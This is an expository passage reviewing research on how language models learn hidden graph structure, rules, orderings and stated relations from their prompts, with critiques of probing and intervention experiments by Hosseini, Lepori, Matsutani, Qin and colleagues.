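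The researchers placed the test walk either within the first 64 words or near the end of a prompt of up to 1,024 words. In a third condition, they placed it near the end and also once near the start. They compared the model's scores for the current word's neighbours with its scores for other words. These scores were similar after a short context, but the neighbours scored clearly higher after a long one. The earlier appearance of the test walk changed the neighbours' scores by only 0.10 standard deviations (effect size d = 0.10). The researchers infer that the model does not rely solely on copying and uses a learned representation of the graph.

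The result doesn't support that inference, because excluding four-word runs leaves all the pairs in place. The grid's 60 links give 120 ordered pairs, and a 1,024-word walk contains each pair eight or nine times on average. Repeating the test walk adds one more occurrence of each of its pairs, which would barely affect a model that copies pairs. The experiment is evidence, though, that the model can do more than continue long passages it has read before.

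### How much the path bends

Hosseini and colleagues also measured the shape of the path that the activations trace from word to word. If $x_k$ is the activation for the $k$-th word at some layer, the step to the next word is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the path turns at that point by

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}\right).$$

An angle of 0° means the path goes straight, and 180° means it doubles back. The average angle is the path's curvature, and straightening is the drop in curvature between the first layer and a later one. The idea is that a model can predict the next point on a straight path by extending the line.

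In the middle layers, paths were straighter after a long context than after a short one (d = 0.75). Whether the test walk had appeared before made no measurable difference. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated with the neighbours' scores at 0.99, but both rise as the context grows, so five averages would correlate strongly under almost any explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not intervene on the geometry.

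Blending neighbours can also straighten a path. In the six-node ring from the previous section, the original vectors are all perpendicular, so a walk around the ring turns by 120° at every step. Adding half of each neighbour's vector to each node's own reduces the turn to about 76°. Straightening is therefore no evidence that a model has inferred anything beyond the pairs.

Straightening also does not accompany every kind of in-context learning. When the model learned from a few examples to answer with a country's capital, the path straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer but not over the answers. Straightening seems to reflect how predictable the continuation is more than whether the model succeeds at the task.

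### Four words for each node

The second task in Hosseini and colleagues' study, the walk over hidden nodes described earlier, is a better test of inference. It uses a 4-by-4 grid with four possible words for each node. The researchers left certain transitions between words out of the prompt and included them only in the test walk.

This design largely avoids the problem with "milk" and "sand". Two linked nodes have 16 possible word pairs in each direction, which makes 768 ordered pairs across the grid. A walk of 2,048 words includes each pair fewer than three times on average, so a missing pair is weak evidence that the nodes are not linked.

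Suppose "rain" and "snow" belong to one node and "dog" and "cat" to a neighbouring one. The prompt contains "rain cat" and "snow dog" but never "rain dog". A model that had inferred the two nodes and their link could still predict "dog" after "rain".

In the test with withheld transitions, the gap between neighbours and non-neighbours was much larger than after a short context (d = 2.2) but smaller than for ordinary test walks after a long context (d = 0.78). The path was also straighter than after a short context (d = 0.6). The researchers conclude that the model had learned the hidden graph.

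An exact copier could not predict "dog" in this example, but it might still pass the test. The scoring rule combines the scores of all the words at neighbouring nodes, and the paper gives no separate score for the withheld word. After "rain", between 8 and 16 words are valid, and the prompt would have shown most of them following "rain". A copier could therefore favour the valid words as a group without giving "dog" any extra probability. A separate score for "dog" would show whether the model favours it too.

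The choice of words is another problem, because the four words at each node came from one category, such as animals, food or body parts, and the model could have learned in training which words belonged together. If induction heads also match similar words, as Olsson and colleagues suspect, they could predict after "rain" whatever had followed "snow", even if the model had not learned from the prompt that the two words share a node.

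The study lacks an obvious control, which is to give each node four unrelated words. If "rain", "spoon", "uncle" and "Tuesday" shared a node, the only clue that they belonged together would be that they appeared among the same other words. A model that still predicted the withheld transitions must have found the groups in the prompt. If it failed, the original result probably depended on knowledge from training.

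Even with unrelated words, a learner could succeed without a map of the whole grid. If two words share most of their successors, it could infer that they share the rest, much as Mark and colleagues' smoothing learner filled gaps.

### When all the rules reverse

The hidden structure can also be a rule. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts a task that neuroscientists had used while recording from the human hippocampus. Each trial presents one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and the correct response is "left" or "right". Two sets of rules assign opposite responses to every word, and the active set changes without warning every 15 to 32 trials. The model reads all past trials as text, including the correct responses and rewards, then responds to the current word.

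If "baf" used to mean "left" and the latest trial shows that it now means "right", a learner that has inferred two sets of rules can immediately change its answer for "teq" as well, while one that treats each word separately will keep giving the old answer until the text shows a new one. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the first trial with a different word after each change had become visible. They classified a session as showing inference if the model answered significantly more than half of these trials correctly, which takes at least 10 correct answers when the rules change 12 times.

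They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models showed inference in only 16.2% of sessions, much less often than people did, although larger models showed it more often than smaller ones. Average accuracy on the critical trial was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) also report limited flexibility on another reversal task, in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*.

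Zeng and Wang then checked whether the models represented the active rules in the same way for every word. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of rules from activations for two of the invented words, then tested it on the other two. It was correct 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in the rest, and the difference was largest in the upper layers. This suggests that the models' representation of the active rules depended less on the individual word in sessions with inference.

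A reusable code was not enough for inference, though. Even in sessions without inference, a classifier could identify the active rules about 90% of the time just before the next word appeared, so the information was available but the models often failed to apply it.

Copying could also produce correct answers here if it used more than one word of context. The two sets of rules alternate over 10 to 16 blocks, so most of the text repeats rules the model has already seen. If an earlier block contained "baf right" followed by "teq left", a model could match the "baf right" line and the current "teq", and copy "left". With four invented words, only 16 pairs of consecutive words are possible, and one block typically shows most of them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes attention heads that help with this kind of matching by finding places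 where a longer chain of preceding tokens is the same. This lets induction heads choose between several possible successors.

Zeng and Wang could test this by leaving some word sequences out of every earlier block that has the same rules. A model that relied on matching longer stretches of text would then have nothing to copy, but a model that had inferred the active rules could still answer.

They tested whether changing the geometry changes behaviour by training the models further in two ways. Ordinary next-word training on other sessions of the task, with new invented words, raised the share of sessions showing inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. It also made the shift in activations between the two sets of rules more consistent. The second method rewarded only that kind of consistency, with no direct training in predicting the answers, and the share rose to 43.2%. It had little effect when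 applied to the lower layers alone.

The second result is the stronger evidence that geometry matters. But the training used the true rules and responses as labels, so it may have helped by making this information easier to read, whether or not the shifts became parallel. A comparison that separated the sets of rules equally well without making the shifts parallel would help distinguish these explanations. Both methods also changed the weights, so neither shows how the original models reached their correct answers.

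### Working out an order without storing it

A prompt might state that Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, without comparing Leo with Owen. A model that only recalls stated pairs cannot determine which of those two is taller, but a model could infer it in at least two ways. It could order everyone by height as it reads and then compare positions, or it could follow the chain of comparisons only when asked.

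*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these methods by their errors. With a stored ordering, people who are far apart in it should be easier to compare, because their positions are less likely to be confused. Following a chain gets harder with distance, because each step can go wrong. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds 81% of the time and a five-step chain 59%.

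In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar orderings, such as countries by population, but fell with distance when the items were new people ordered by height. Forty human participants showed the same reversal between an ordering they had learned and one they had just been given. Russin and colleagues conclude that models usually work through the chain of relations link by link when the relations are new. Most models also needed to write more reasoning before answering questions about longer chains.

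A model could answer questions about either end of the order with a simple shortcut, because the tallest person never appears as the shorter one in a stated pair and the shortest never appears as the taller one. This shortcut would help most with distant pairs, which usually include someone near an end. It would therefore make accuracy rise with distance, so it doesn't explain the fall.

The distance effect is indirect evidence about what happens inside the large models, since Russin and colleagues intervened only on small networks they had trained themselves. But the effect shows why a correct answer about an unseen relation is weak evidence for a map. The model may derive the relation when asked, without ever representing the complete order.

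Training also affects whether a model can infer relations that the prompt doesn't state. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes transformers trained to answer questions about orderings given in the prompt. Transformers trained only on questions about adjacent items did well on pairs stated in the prompt but failed on the others. Transformers whose training also included questions about non-adjacent items learned to infer the missing relations.

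### Predicting hidden states without naming them

An unseen node can also be a state with no name of its own, like the two doors in the word grid or the grey stretches in Sun and colleagues' corridors. A standard mathematical version is the hidden Markov model. At each step, a hidden state produces an observation and then changes to another state, both according to certain probabilities. The learner sees only the observations.

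Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that language models can predict such sequences almost as well as theoretically possible. In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), they compared 12 open models with several known algorithms in 75 settings, all with four hidden states and some with only two possible observations. As the context grew towards 4,096 observations, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor given all the true probabilities.

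No single algorithm matched the models in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch, which explicitly estimates the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, because it does well with little context while the language models improve gradually. One of the remaining candidates, the spectral method, keeps a running estimate of the hidden state. Others predict directly from the last few observations, without representing hidden states. A small transformer they trained on one fixed hidden Markov model learned one of these direct methods.

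A learner can therefore predict almost perfectly with only a short memory of the text. In the word grid with two doors, a learner that matched the last two words would predict correctly after both "bird door" and "phone door" without representing the doors as two places. To rule this out, a test has to put the distinguishing word further back than the learner can remember, as the long grey corridor did for the mice.

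## Can a model use the structure it has encoded?

A person who had worked out the word grid could do more than guess the next word. They could also work out, for example, that "mango" is two squares below "sand". In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave language models tasks like this. The models often failed, even though their activations had come to resemble the hidden graph.

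Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it does not. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. Park and colleagues changed the coordinates of a walk's last word and found that the prediction changed too, which is some evidence that the coordinates were deployable for continuing the walk. The same coordinates could still be inert in a different task.

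### A measure that includes distant words

The experiments used four openly available models trained to follow instructions: the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 3, and the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. The hidden graphs were 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As in the earlier work, the models read random walks on the grids and random pairs of neighbours from the lines.

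Dirichlet energy looks mainly at neighbours, so Lepori and colleagues added distance correlation, which covers every pair of words:

$$D_C = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\lVert \bar h_i - \bar h_j\rVert,\; d_{ij}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ on the grid or line. The measure is 1 if distances between the word averages increase exactly linearly with distances on the graph.

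The square A-B-C-D from earlier is also a 2-by-2 grid. If the word averages are at the corners in the right order, neighbours are at distance 1 and opposite words at distance $\sqrt{2}$, so the correlation is 1. Swapping B and C lowers it to −0.5. Shrinking the square changes neither correlation.

However, a high score doesn't show that the model inferred anything. In the six-node ring from the discussion of copying, one round of blending with immediate neighbours is enough to raise the distance correlation to about 0.94.

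### Predicting after a change of speaker

In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues compared two ways of asking for the next word. In the prefilled condition, they placed the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, they placed the walk in the user's message and asked the model to reply with the next word, so a few formatting tokens marking the change of speaker separated the walk from the answer.

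For each model, graph and condition, the researchers chose the context length that gave the highest distance correlation near the end of the network, and tested 1,000 random arrangements of words. The models reliably gave a valid next word when they could continue directly, but struggled after the change of speaker, even with longer contexts. The representations were about equally good in both conditions and, if anything, slightly better in the instruction condition.

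The design adapts a finding from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which reported that models predict the next word less well when they have to delay the prediction. Those experiments used ordinary sentences, where a poor prediction might mean that the model had not understood the sentence. With a hidden graph, researchers can check separately whether the activations contain the relevant structure.

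The result still doesn't isolate the use of a map. When a walk ends at "milk" and the model continues it directly, an induction head can use "milk" to look up what followed it before. After the change of speaker, the current token is a formatting marker, which has no useful match in the walk, so the model has to find the walk's last word before it can look up that word's neighbours. A model with only an induction circuit and no map would therefore do well in the prefilled condition and badly in the instruction condition.

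The measurements also came from activations within the walk. They show that the layout was equally clear there, but they don't show whether that information reached the position where the model had to answer.

### Two squares down

Lepori and colleagues call their second task adaptive world modelling. The model reads a walk, then a few examples of a rule that maps one position to another, and has to apply the rule to a new word.

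Suppose the walk comes from the word grid, and the rule is "two squares down". The examples might map "apple" to "car", "house" to "plane", "box" to "sun", "bird" to "egg", "milk" to "opera" and "math" to "phone". The model must then complete the pair that begins with "sand". The answer is "mango", which never comes straight after "sand" in the walk because "sun" lies between them. The model can't infer from the walk which direction is "down", since turning the grid on its side produces the same walks. It only has to detect that all the examples go two steps in the same direction, and do the same from "sand".

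The researchers tested one-step and two-step rules on every graph. On the 5-by-5 grid, they also tested a rule that moves two squares down and one across. They usually gave ten examples. The two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid has only eight possible pairs, so they gave six examples.

Guessing can score quite well on these tasks. For the one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculated the score of a guesser that picks any word seen next to the query word. The last column extends the calculation to a guesser that picks any word exactly two steps away.

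| Hidden graph | One-step rule, guessing a neighbour | Two-step rule, guessing a word two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word line | 53.3% | 57.1% |
| 25-word line | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2% | 21.0% |

The open models did poorly throughout. One of their best results on the two-step rule was about 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid, where they also scored about 40% on the one-step rule.

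Even this may depend little on the grid. In the two-step example, no word is both a starting point and an answer, so the six examples and the query rule out 13 of the 16 words. Only "mango", "rock" and "code" remain, and a model choosing among them at random would be right a third of the time without having read the walk.

On the one-step rule, the models did worse than a simple strategy that needs no map. Guessing among a word's neighbours, excluding any that had already appeared as answers, would score about 59% on the 4-by-4 grid. The models evidently use neighbouring pairs when they continue a walk, but they did not use them effectively here, so the difficulty can't lie only in using the overall layout.

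### What happens when the prompt states the layout

A model might also fail because it can't learn the rule from the examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was typically much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules. So the models could often learn the rule when they were given the layout explicitly.

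The coordinates reveal the graph, but they also give the model row and column numbers, so it can solve the task by adding 2 to a row number. A list of links would be a closer comparison to the walk, because the model would still have to work out which moves go in the same direction. If it did well with the links but not with the walk, the problem would more clearly lie in how it stores or retrieves what it learned from the walk.

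The researchers also compared the representations of the same words in the walk and in the examples. Normalised Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, so the representations fitted the graph less well. They take this as further evidence that the model doesn't use what it learned from the walk.

Blending could produce the same decline, because the word before "milk" in the examples is usually a label such as "Input" rather than one of its neighbours on the graph. When the rule has two steps, the nearby word in each example is also two steps away on the graph. The weaker layout in the examples shows that the model doesn't fully rebuild it whenever the words reappear. But attention heads could still retrieve the layout from the walk, so the model may still use the earlier representation.

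### Models that write out their reasoning

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, commercial models that can write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Each read a walk of 1,500 words or 1,500 pairs. These models generally did better than the open ones. Some had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but the models' accuracy collapsed on grids.

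A line is easier than the grid even for a model that can follow individual links, because a line has only one axis and at most two words are two steps from the query. On the 4-by-4 grid, up to six words are two steps away, and the model has to identify which of them lies in the same direction as the examples.

Both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they had no trouble with the rule itself. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The test counted any such mention as correct, even if the model had not placed any words on the grid. Telling the models the grid's size and that the examples mapped positions to positions improved accuracy on the rule task, but not to 100%.

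Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised that model's accuracy. On next-word prediction, most of these commercial models handled the change of speaker, so the failure in the first experiment is not a general limit of language models.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones perform better. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on the two-step task. With 32 solved problems in the prompt, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. The researchers turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini, so these tests don't measure what current models can do when they reason at length.

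### Did the models recognise the task?

Calling the encoded structure "inert" is a causal claim, but Lepori and colleagues inferred it from good geometry and poor answers, without intervening on any activations. The answers could also be poor because the prompt format was unhelpful, or because the models did not connect the examples to the walk.

The researchers tried to rule out both possibilities. The open models had received the rule task as the start of their own reply, so the researchers moved the whole task into the user's message for the largest Gemma model, but accuracy stayed about the same. A longer walk didn't improve this model's accuracy either.

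To make the link between walk and examples clearer, one experiment gave the models three rounds on the same 5-by-5 grid, each with a 500-word walk and three examples. The models still did poorly on the final query. But every round used the same arrangement of words, so the examples could have come from a fixed dictionary in which "apple" always maps to "car". A reader would have no reason to think that the answers depended on the walk. Rearranging the words each round would show that the walk determines the answers.

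Matsutani and colleagues made this change by giving the model up to 32 solved problems before the final query. Each problem had its own walk, examples and answer, and used fruit names in a new arrangement. Each walk contained 48 to 80 words, and they excluded queries whose answer had appeared exactly two places before or after the query word in the walk. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the solved problems came from graphs of a different shape.

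Much of this improvement came from elimination. On the 4-by-4 grid, models increasingly chose one of the three words that the examples had not used. The strongest evidence came from shuffling the final walk, which removed the information about which words were neighbours. The Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, still did almost as well as with a real walk.

The newer commercial models did clearly better with a real walk, so they must have used its order. As these models saw more solved problems, the share of correct answers among those that used one of the three remaining words also rose well above a third. A model can therefore fail at first and succeed once the prompt makes the task clear, without any change to its weights. This makes a single failed prompt weaker evidence that a model can't use its representation, but it doesn't show that the successful models used a map.

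### The same layout in a different place

Matsutani and colleagues also measured how the solved problems affected the activations. In the middle of Qwen3-4B-Base, their linear probe for links ranked a linked pair above an unlinked pair 78% of the time with no solved problems and 76% with 16. Normalised Dirichlet energy also barely changed.

But the directions the probe used did change. The researchers measured the overlap between the planes found by different probes, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the last layer, the overlap between the plane for no solved problems and the plane for 16 was only 0.19, compared with 0.88 between the planes for 16 and 32. The layout was about as easy to decode as before, but it had largely moved to other directions.

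Distance correlation and Dirichlet energy cannot detect such a move, because they depend only on the distances between the words' representations. Rotating all the representations together changes neither measure, but it may matter to later layers, which may use only some directions. The equal scores in the first experiment by Lepori and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that the layout was equally accessible in both conditions.

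In Zeng and Wang's rule-reversal task, the form of the representation also differed between sessions with and without inference. Structure that looks unused under one measure may be encoded in a form that later layers cannot easily use.

### Erasing the graph

An intervention can test more directly whether the model uses the graph structure. Matsutani and colleagues removed the graph directions from the activations of the words in the final walk, at every layer. They then retrained the probe to find any remaining graph directions, removed those too, and continued for 20 rounds. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The table gives the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 4-by-4 grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability falls by about 10%.

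| Directions changed | No solved problems | 16 solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Graph directions | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the graph did less harm than the random change when there were no solved problems, but more when there were 16. The harm from removing the graph increased relative to the random change in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five graphs, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that solved problems increase the model's use of the graph, though that use remains partial.

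The conclusion depends heavily on the control, because removing the graph did not consistently become more damaging. Across the 15 combinations, the harm from removing it rose in eight and fell in seven, whereas the harm from random changes fell in all 15. Comparing the two kinds of change is reasonable if solved problems make the model more robust to disturbance in general, which they may.

The small effect of the removal without solved problems is consistent with the model largely not using the representation there. It doesn't prove this, because the removal was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe in the middle of Qwen3-4B-Base still ranked linked pairs above unlinked ones about 70% of the time, so the model could have used the information that remained.

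Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried adding structure instead of removing it. They took the average difference between Llama-3.1-8B's activations for grid walks and ring walks, and added a multiple of it to the last activation of new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference about 45% of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, while random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Predictions of grid links absent from the ring prompt were much harder to shift. The experiment is evidence that the model can use the structure it has encoded to continue a walk, but it did not test whether the same signal affects other tasks.

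A stronger test of flexible use would combine the rule task with a controlled change to the map. Researchers could swap the encoded places of "mango" and "code" while leaving each word's identity intact, then ask again for the word two squares below "sand". A model that used the map should switch its answer to "code". If it kept answering "mango", and the swap was known to change its predictions when it continued the walk, that would be good evidence that it did not use the encoded layout for the rule task. Separating a word's place from its identity is difficult, but it is easier when the prompt states the relations explicitly.

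## How are relations stated in a prompt stored?

In a walk through the word grid, the model has to work out every link from the order of the words. Qin and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the prompt states the relations in ordinary sentences, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then asked about a relation that the prompt only implies, such as who Carol's grandmother is. Large models usually answer correctly, so they clearly use the stated relations. They seem to store these mostly as separate links, which they combine when a question requires it, rather than as positions on a shared map.

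### Three names and two sentences

Each prompt named three people or things and stated two relations between them. The relations came from 14 settings in four families:

| Family | Settings | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | 2 | Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol | Alice is Carol's grandmother |
| Orderings | 8 | Alice is taller than Beth; Beth is taller than Carol | Alice is taller than Carol |
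| Signed interactions | 2 | gene axs activates bpy; bpy represses chh | axs represses chh |
| Equivalence | 2 | x equals y; y equals z | x equals z |

Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion weights. They instructed the models to answer in one word, and to answer "Unknown" if the sentences did not settle the question. They included no solved examples in the prompt and did not train the models on the task.

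Models with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably in most settings. They still did when random three-letter strings replaced the ordinary names, so they were not relying on what they had learned about particular names. But correct answers alone are weak evidence of how the models store relations, because a problem with three names has few possible wrong answers. Changing what the models have stored gives stronger evidence.

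### Mixing the internal states of two prompts

In what they call a mosaic experiment, Qin and colleagues ran two or more prompts, recorded the activations at the words of the two sentences at every layer, and combined parts of them into a mixture. They then had the model answer a question with the mixture in place of the original activations, and used its answers to determine which relations the mixture encodes. Because the model itself does the decoding, this method avoids a weakness of probes, which can find information that the model never uses.

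The method builds on similar interventions in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied how a model that reads about a green square and a blue circle keeps each colour with the right shape. They found that models attach vectors, which they call binding IDs, to entities and their attributes to record which belong together.

Mosaic experiments are hard to interpret when the model can't do the original task. This problem affected some results for smaller models and for gene networks.

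### Separating the relation from the name

The first mosaic experiment used two prompts with the same wording but different names. One was about Alice, Beth and Carol, as before, and the other put Daisy, Eve and Fiona in their places, in that order. The researchers kept all the activations from the first prompt except those at the first "Beth", which they replaced with those at the first "Eve".

Models might record a relation as an attribute of one of the people in it. Earlier research suggests that they store facts learned in training this way. The activations at "Eve" would then include something like "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother even in the mosaic. Alternatively, models might store the relation separately and attach each name to a role in it. The replacement would then put Eve in Beth's role, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

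The models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. In Gemma-3-27B, the model used for most of the detailed results, the probability of "Daisy" barely rose. The models also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice as Carol's grandmother. When asked to name Alice's daughter, Gemma-3-27B divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were now attached to the same role.

The answer about Carol shows that the activations record, independently of her name, that the daughter in the first sentence is also the mother in the second. If "Eve" replaced the first "Beth", the text would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol." A model that stored only the sequence of words, or two separate relations joined only by the name "Beth", would find no daughter for Eve. Results were similar in every setting and in every model that could do the task.

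### Roles may be labels for the order of mention

Qin and colleagues use the term "symbols" for the name-independent labels for the three people. They tested whether these symbols simply record each word's position in the text. In one test, they swapped the activations at "Alice" and the first "Beth" after the model had read the sentences, so that each received the other's position encoding. In another, they added spaces before the sentences to record each name at the other's usual position. Neither change affected the answers much, so the models do not seem to rely on exact token positions.

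These tests don't rule out a coarser code that marks people as the first, second and third mentioned. Adding spaces doesn't change that order, and a label the model has already assigned would move with the activations. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports such a code, a set of directions that mainly encodes the order in which things appear and affects how the model binds them to their attributes.

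When the model computes the activations at the opening "Alice", it has not yet read "has daughter", so those activations can't encode that Alice is a mother, let alone a grandmother. They probably just give her a label that the model uses later, when it reads the words that state the relation.

Separating order from family role would require a prompt such as "Fiona has mother Eve. Eve has mother Daisy." Daisy is the grandmother but is named last, when the prompt has already given enough information to determine her role. If her activations replaced Carol's in the original prompt, the model should answer as though Carol were a grandmother if the activations carry a label for family role, and as though she were Beth's daughter if they carry a label for order.

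### Moving people between roles by addition

If the activations contain both a name and a role, the simplest way to combine them is addition. For a name $n$ in role $s$, the activations would be approximately

$$a(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s),$$

where $\phi_{\text{name}}$ gives the part that depends on the name and $\phi_{\text{role}}$ the part that depends on the role. Alternatively, the model could use an unrelated pattern for every combination of name and role, so that learning how Daisy looks in two roles would reveal nothing about Alice.

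Take a toy example with vectors of two numbers. Let the name vectors be $(4,1)$ for Alice, $(1,5)$ for Carol and $(2,2)$ for Daisy. Let Alice's original role be $(3,0)$ and Carol's be $(0,2)$. Adding names to roles gives:

| Name | In Alice's role | In Carol's role |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy | (5, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Alice | (7, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Carol | (4, 5) | (1, 7) |

In every row, the right column minus the left column is $(-3,2)$. This difference is the role-swap vector, $\delta$, and we can compute it from Daisy's two vectors alone. Adding $\delta$ to Alice's original vector, $(7,1)$, gives $(4,3)$, the vector for Alice in Carol's role. Subtracting $\delta$ from Carol's original vector, $(1,7)$, gives $(4,5)$, the vector for Carol in Alice's role.

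Qin and colleagues did the same with real activations. They recorded the activations at "Daisy" when she was the first of three generations and again when she was the last, and used the difference to estimate $\delta$. They then added $\delta$ to the activations at "Alice" and subtracted it from those at "Carol" in the original prompt. If names and roles combine by addition, this should make Carol Alice's grandmother. The models gave this answer, and results were similar in most settings and models.

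The clearest exceptions were the three settings about spatial order (east–west, north–south and ahead–behind). The researchers suggest that words after each name may contain copies of its original role, which the intervention did not change. The two equivalence settings can't test the prediction, because exchanging x and z in "x equals y; y equals z" changes nothing. So at most nine of the 14 settings clearly support the prediction. Daisy's role also changed together with her order of mention, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two $\delta$ encodes.

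### Links or coordinates

As with orderings by height, the model could either store only the stated links and combine them when asked, or combine them as it reads and give each person a position in a common coordinate system, much as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does. Qin and colleagues call the first retrospective composition and the second prospective composition.

To distinguish them, the researchers used two prompts that differ only in the first relation. One begins "Alice has daughter Beth" and the other begins "Alice has mother Beth", and both continue with "Beth has daughter Carol". In the first prompt, they replaced the activations for the final words, "has daughter Carol", with those from the second.

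Generation numbers are a simple stand-in for coordinates. In the first prompt, Alice is at 0, Beth at −1 and Carol at −2. In the second, Alice is at 0, Beth at +1 and Carol at 0. If the model stores coordinates, Carol is at 0 in the mosaic, so the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If it stores links, the final words encode only that Carol is Beth's daughter, and the first link still makes Beth Alice's daughter, so the model should still treat Alice as Carol's grandmother.

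Across settings and models, the answers generally matched the prediction for links. This fits Russin and colleagues' evidence that models usually work through newly stated orderings link by link. With only two links, however, coordinates would save the model little work. A network that composes links in a three-person problem might still compute coordinates in a larger problem, where they would be more useful.

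### Exceptions in family trees

When the researchers swapped the two prompts, the results for Gemma-3-27B changed. Most of the mosaic now came from "Alice has mother Beth", and "has daughter Carol" came from the prompt with two daughters. This puts Alice at generation 0, Beth at +1 and Carol at −2.

With the same mosaic, the model answered some questions about Alice and Carol as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, as coordinates predict, but answered another question as links predict. Its answer about Beth and Carol also became unreliable, although both prompts had stated that Carol was Beth's daughter. Coordinates would explain this, because they put Beth three generations above Carol instead of one.

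A simpler explanation is that the transplanted words may have carried a copy of the first link from their original prompt. That could make Carol seem to be Alice's granddaughter, but it doesn't readily explain the trouble with Beth and Carol. Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the link prediction on one question when the prompts were in their original arrangement. Plots of that model's activations fit a mix of both kinds of storage. At the second "daughter", the activations depended on both relations in the prompt, but at "Carol" they depended mainly on the latest one.

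Qin and colleagues conclude that models rely primarily on links but may also have information that combines several relations. They don't know why a model uses links for some questions and combined information for others. They also saw occasional shifts of this kind in orderings, but those are harder to interpret because models often fail to answer "Unknown" when they should. For example, given "Alice is taller than Beth; Beth is shorter than Carol", the correct answer to whether Alice is taller than Carol is "Unknown".

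### From a name to a role and back

A model that stores relations between roles has to translate names into roles and back. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", it must find Beth's role, follow the link to her mother's role, and then find the name attached to that role. Qin and colleagues proposed that different key-value pairs do the two translations. In a name-to-role pair, the key contains the name and the value contains the role, and a role-to-name pair reverses this.

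Because the model has to find the role first, it should need names in the keys of earlier layers and in the values of later layers. To test this, the researchers replaced selected keys and values with averages over 100 prompts that stated the same relations about different people, which removed the information about names. The models still answered correctly when this information remained only in early keys and late values, but failed when it remained only in late keys and early values. The division between early and late layers was halfway through the Gemma and Llama models, but two-thirds of the way through the Qwen models, which did not perform well with a division at the midpoint.

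The researchers then removed names from as many of the remaining keys and values as they could. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, or roughly 1% of the total, spread over many layers, were enough for the model to answer questions that ask for a name. The share kept for yes-or-no questions varied widely, from 0.73% for neural circuits to 11.42% for gene networks in Gemma-3-27B, and was 14.06% for family trees in Llama-3.1-8B. At some stages of the procedure, the model could answer using either the selected keys and values or all the others.

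### A false memory in one direction

If the two translations use different pairs, editing only one of them should make the memory inconsistent. The researchers replaced the information about Alice with information about Daisy in the values of the role-to-name pairs at "Alice", and left the keys unchanged.

After the edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. The first question starts from Alice's name, uses an unedited pair to find her role, and ends with Beth's name. The second ends by finding the name for Alice's old role, and the edited pair now gives the wrong name. No consistent family tree gives both answers, so the result is good evidence that the model does not look up a single record of the relation.

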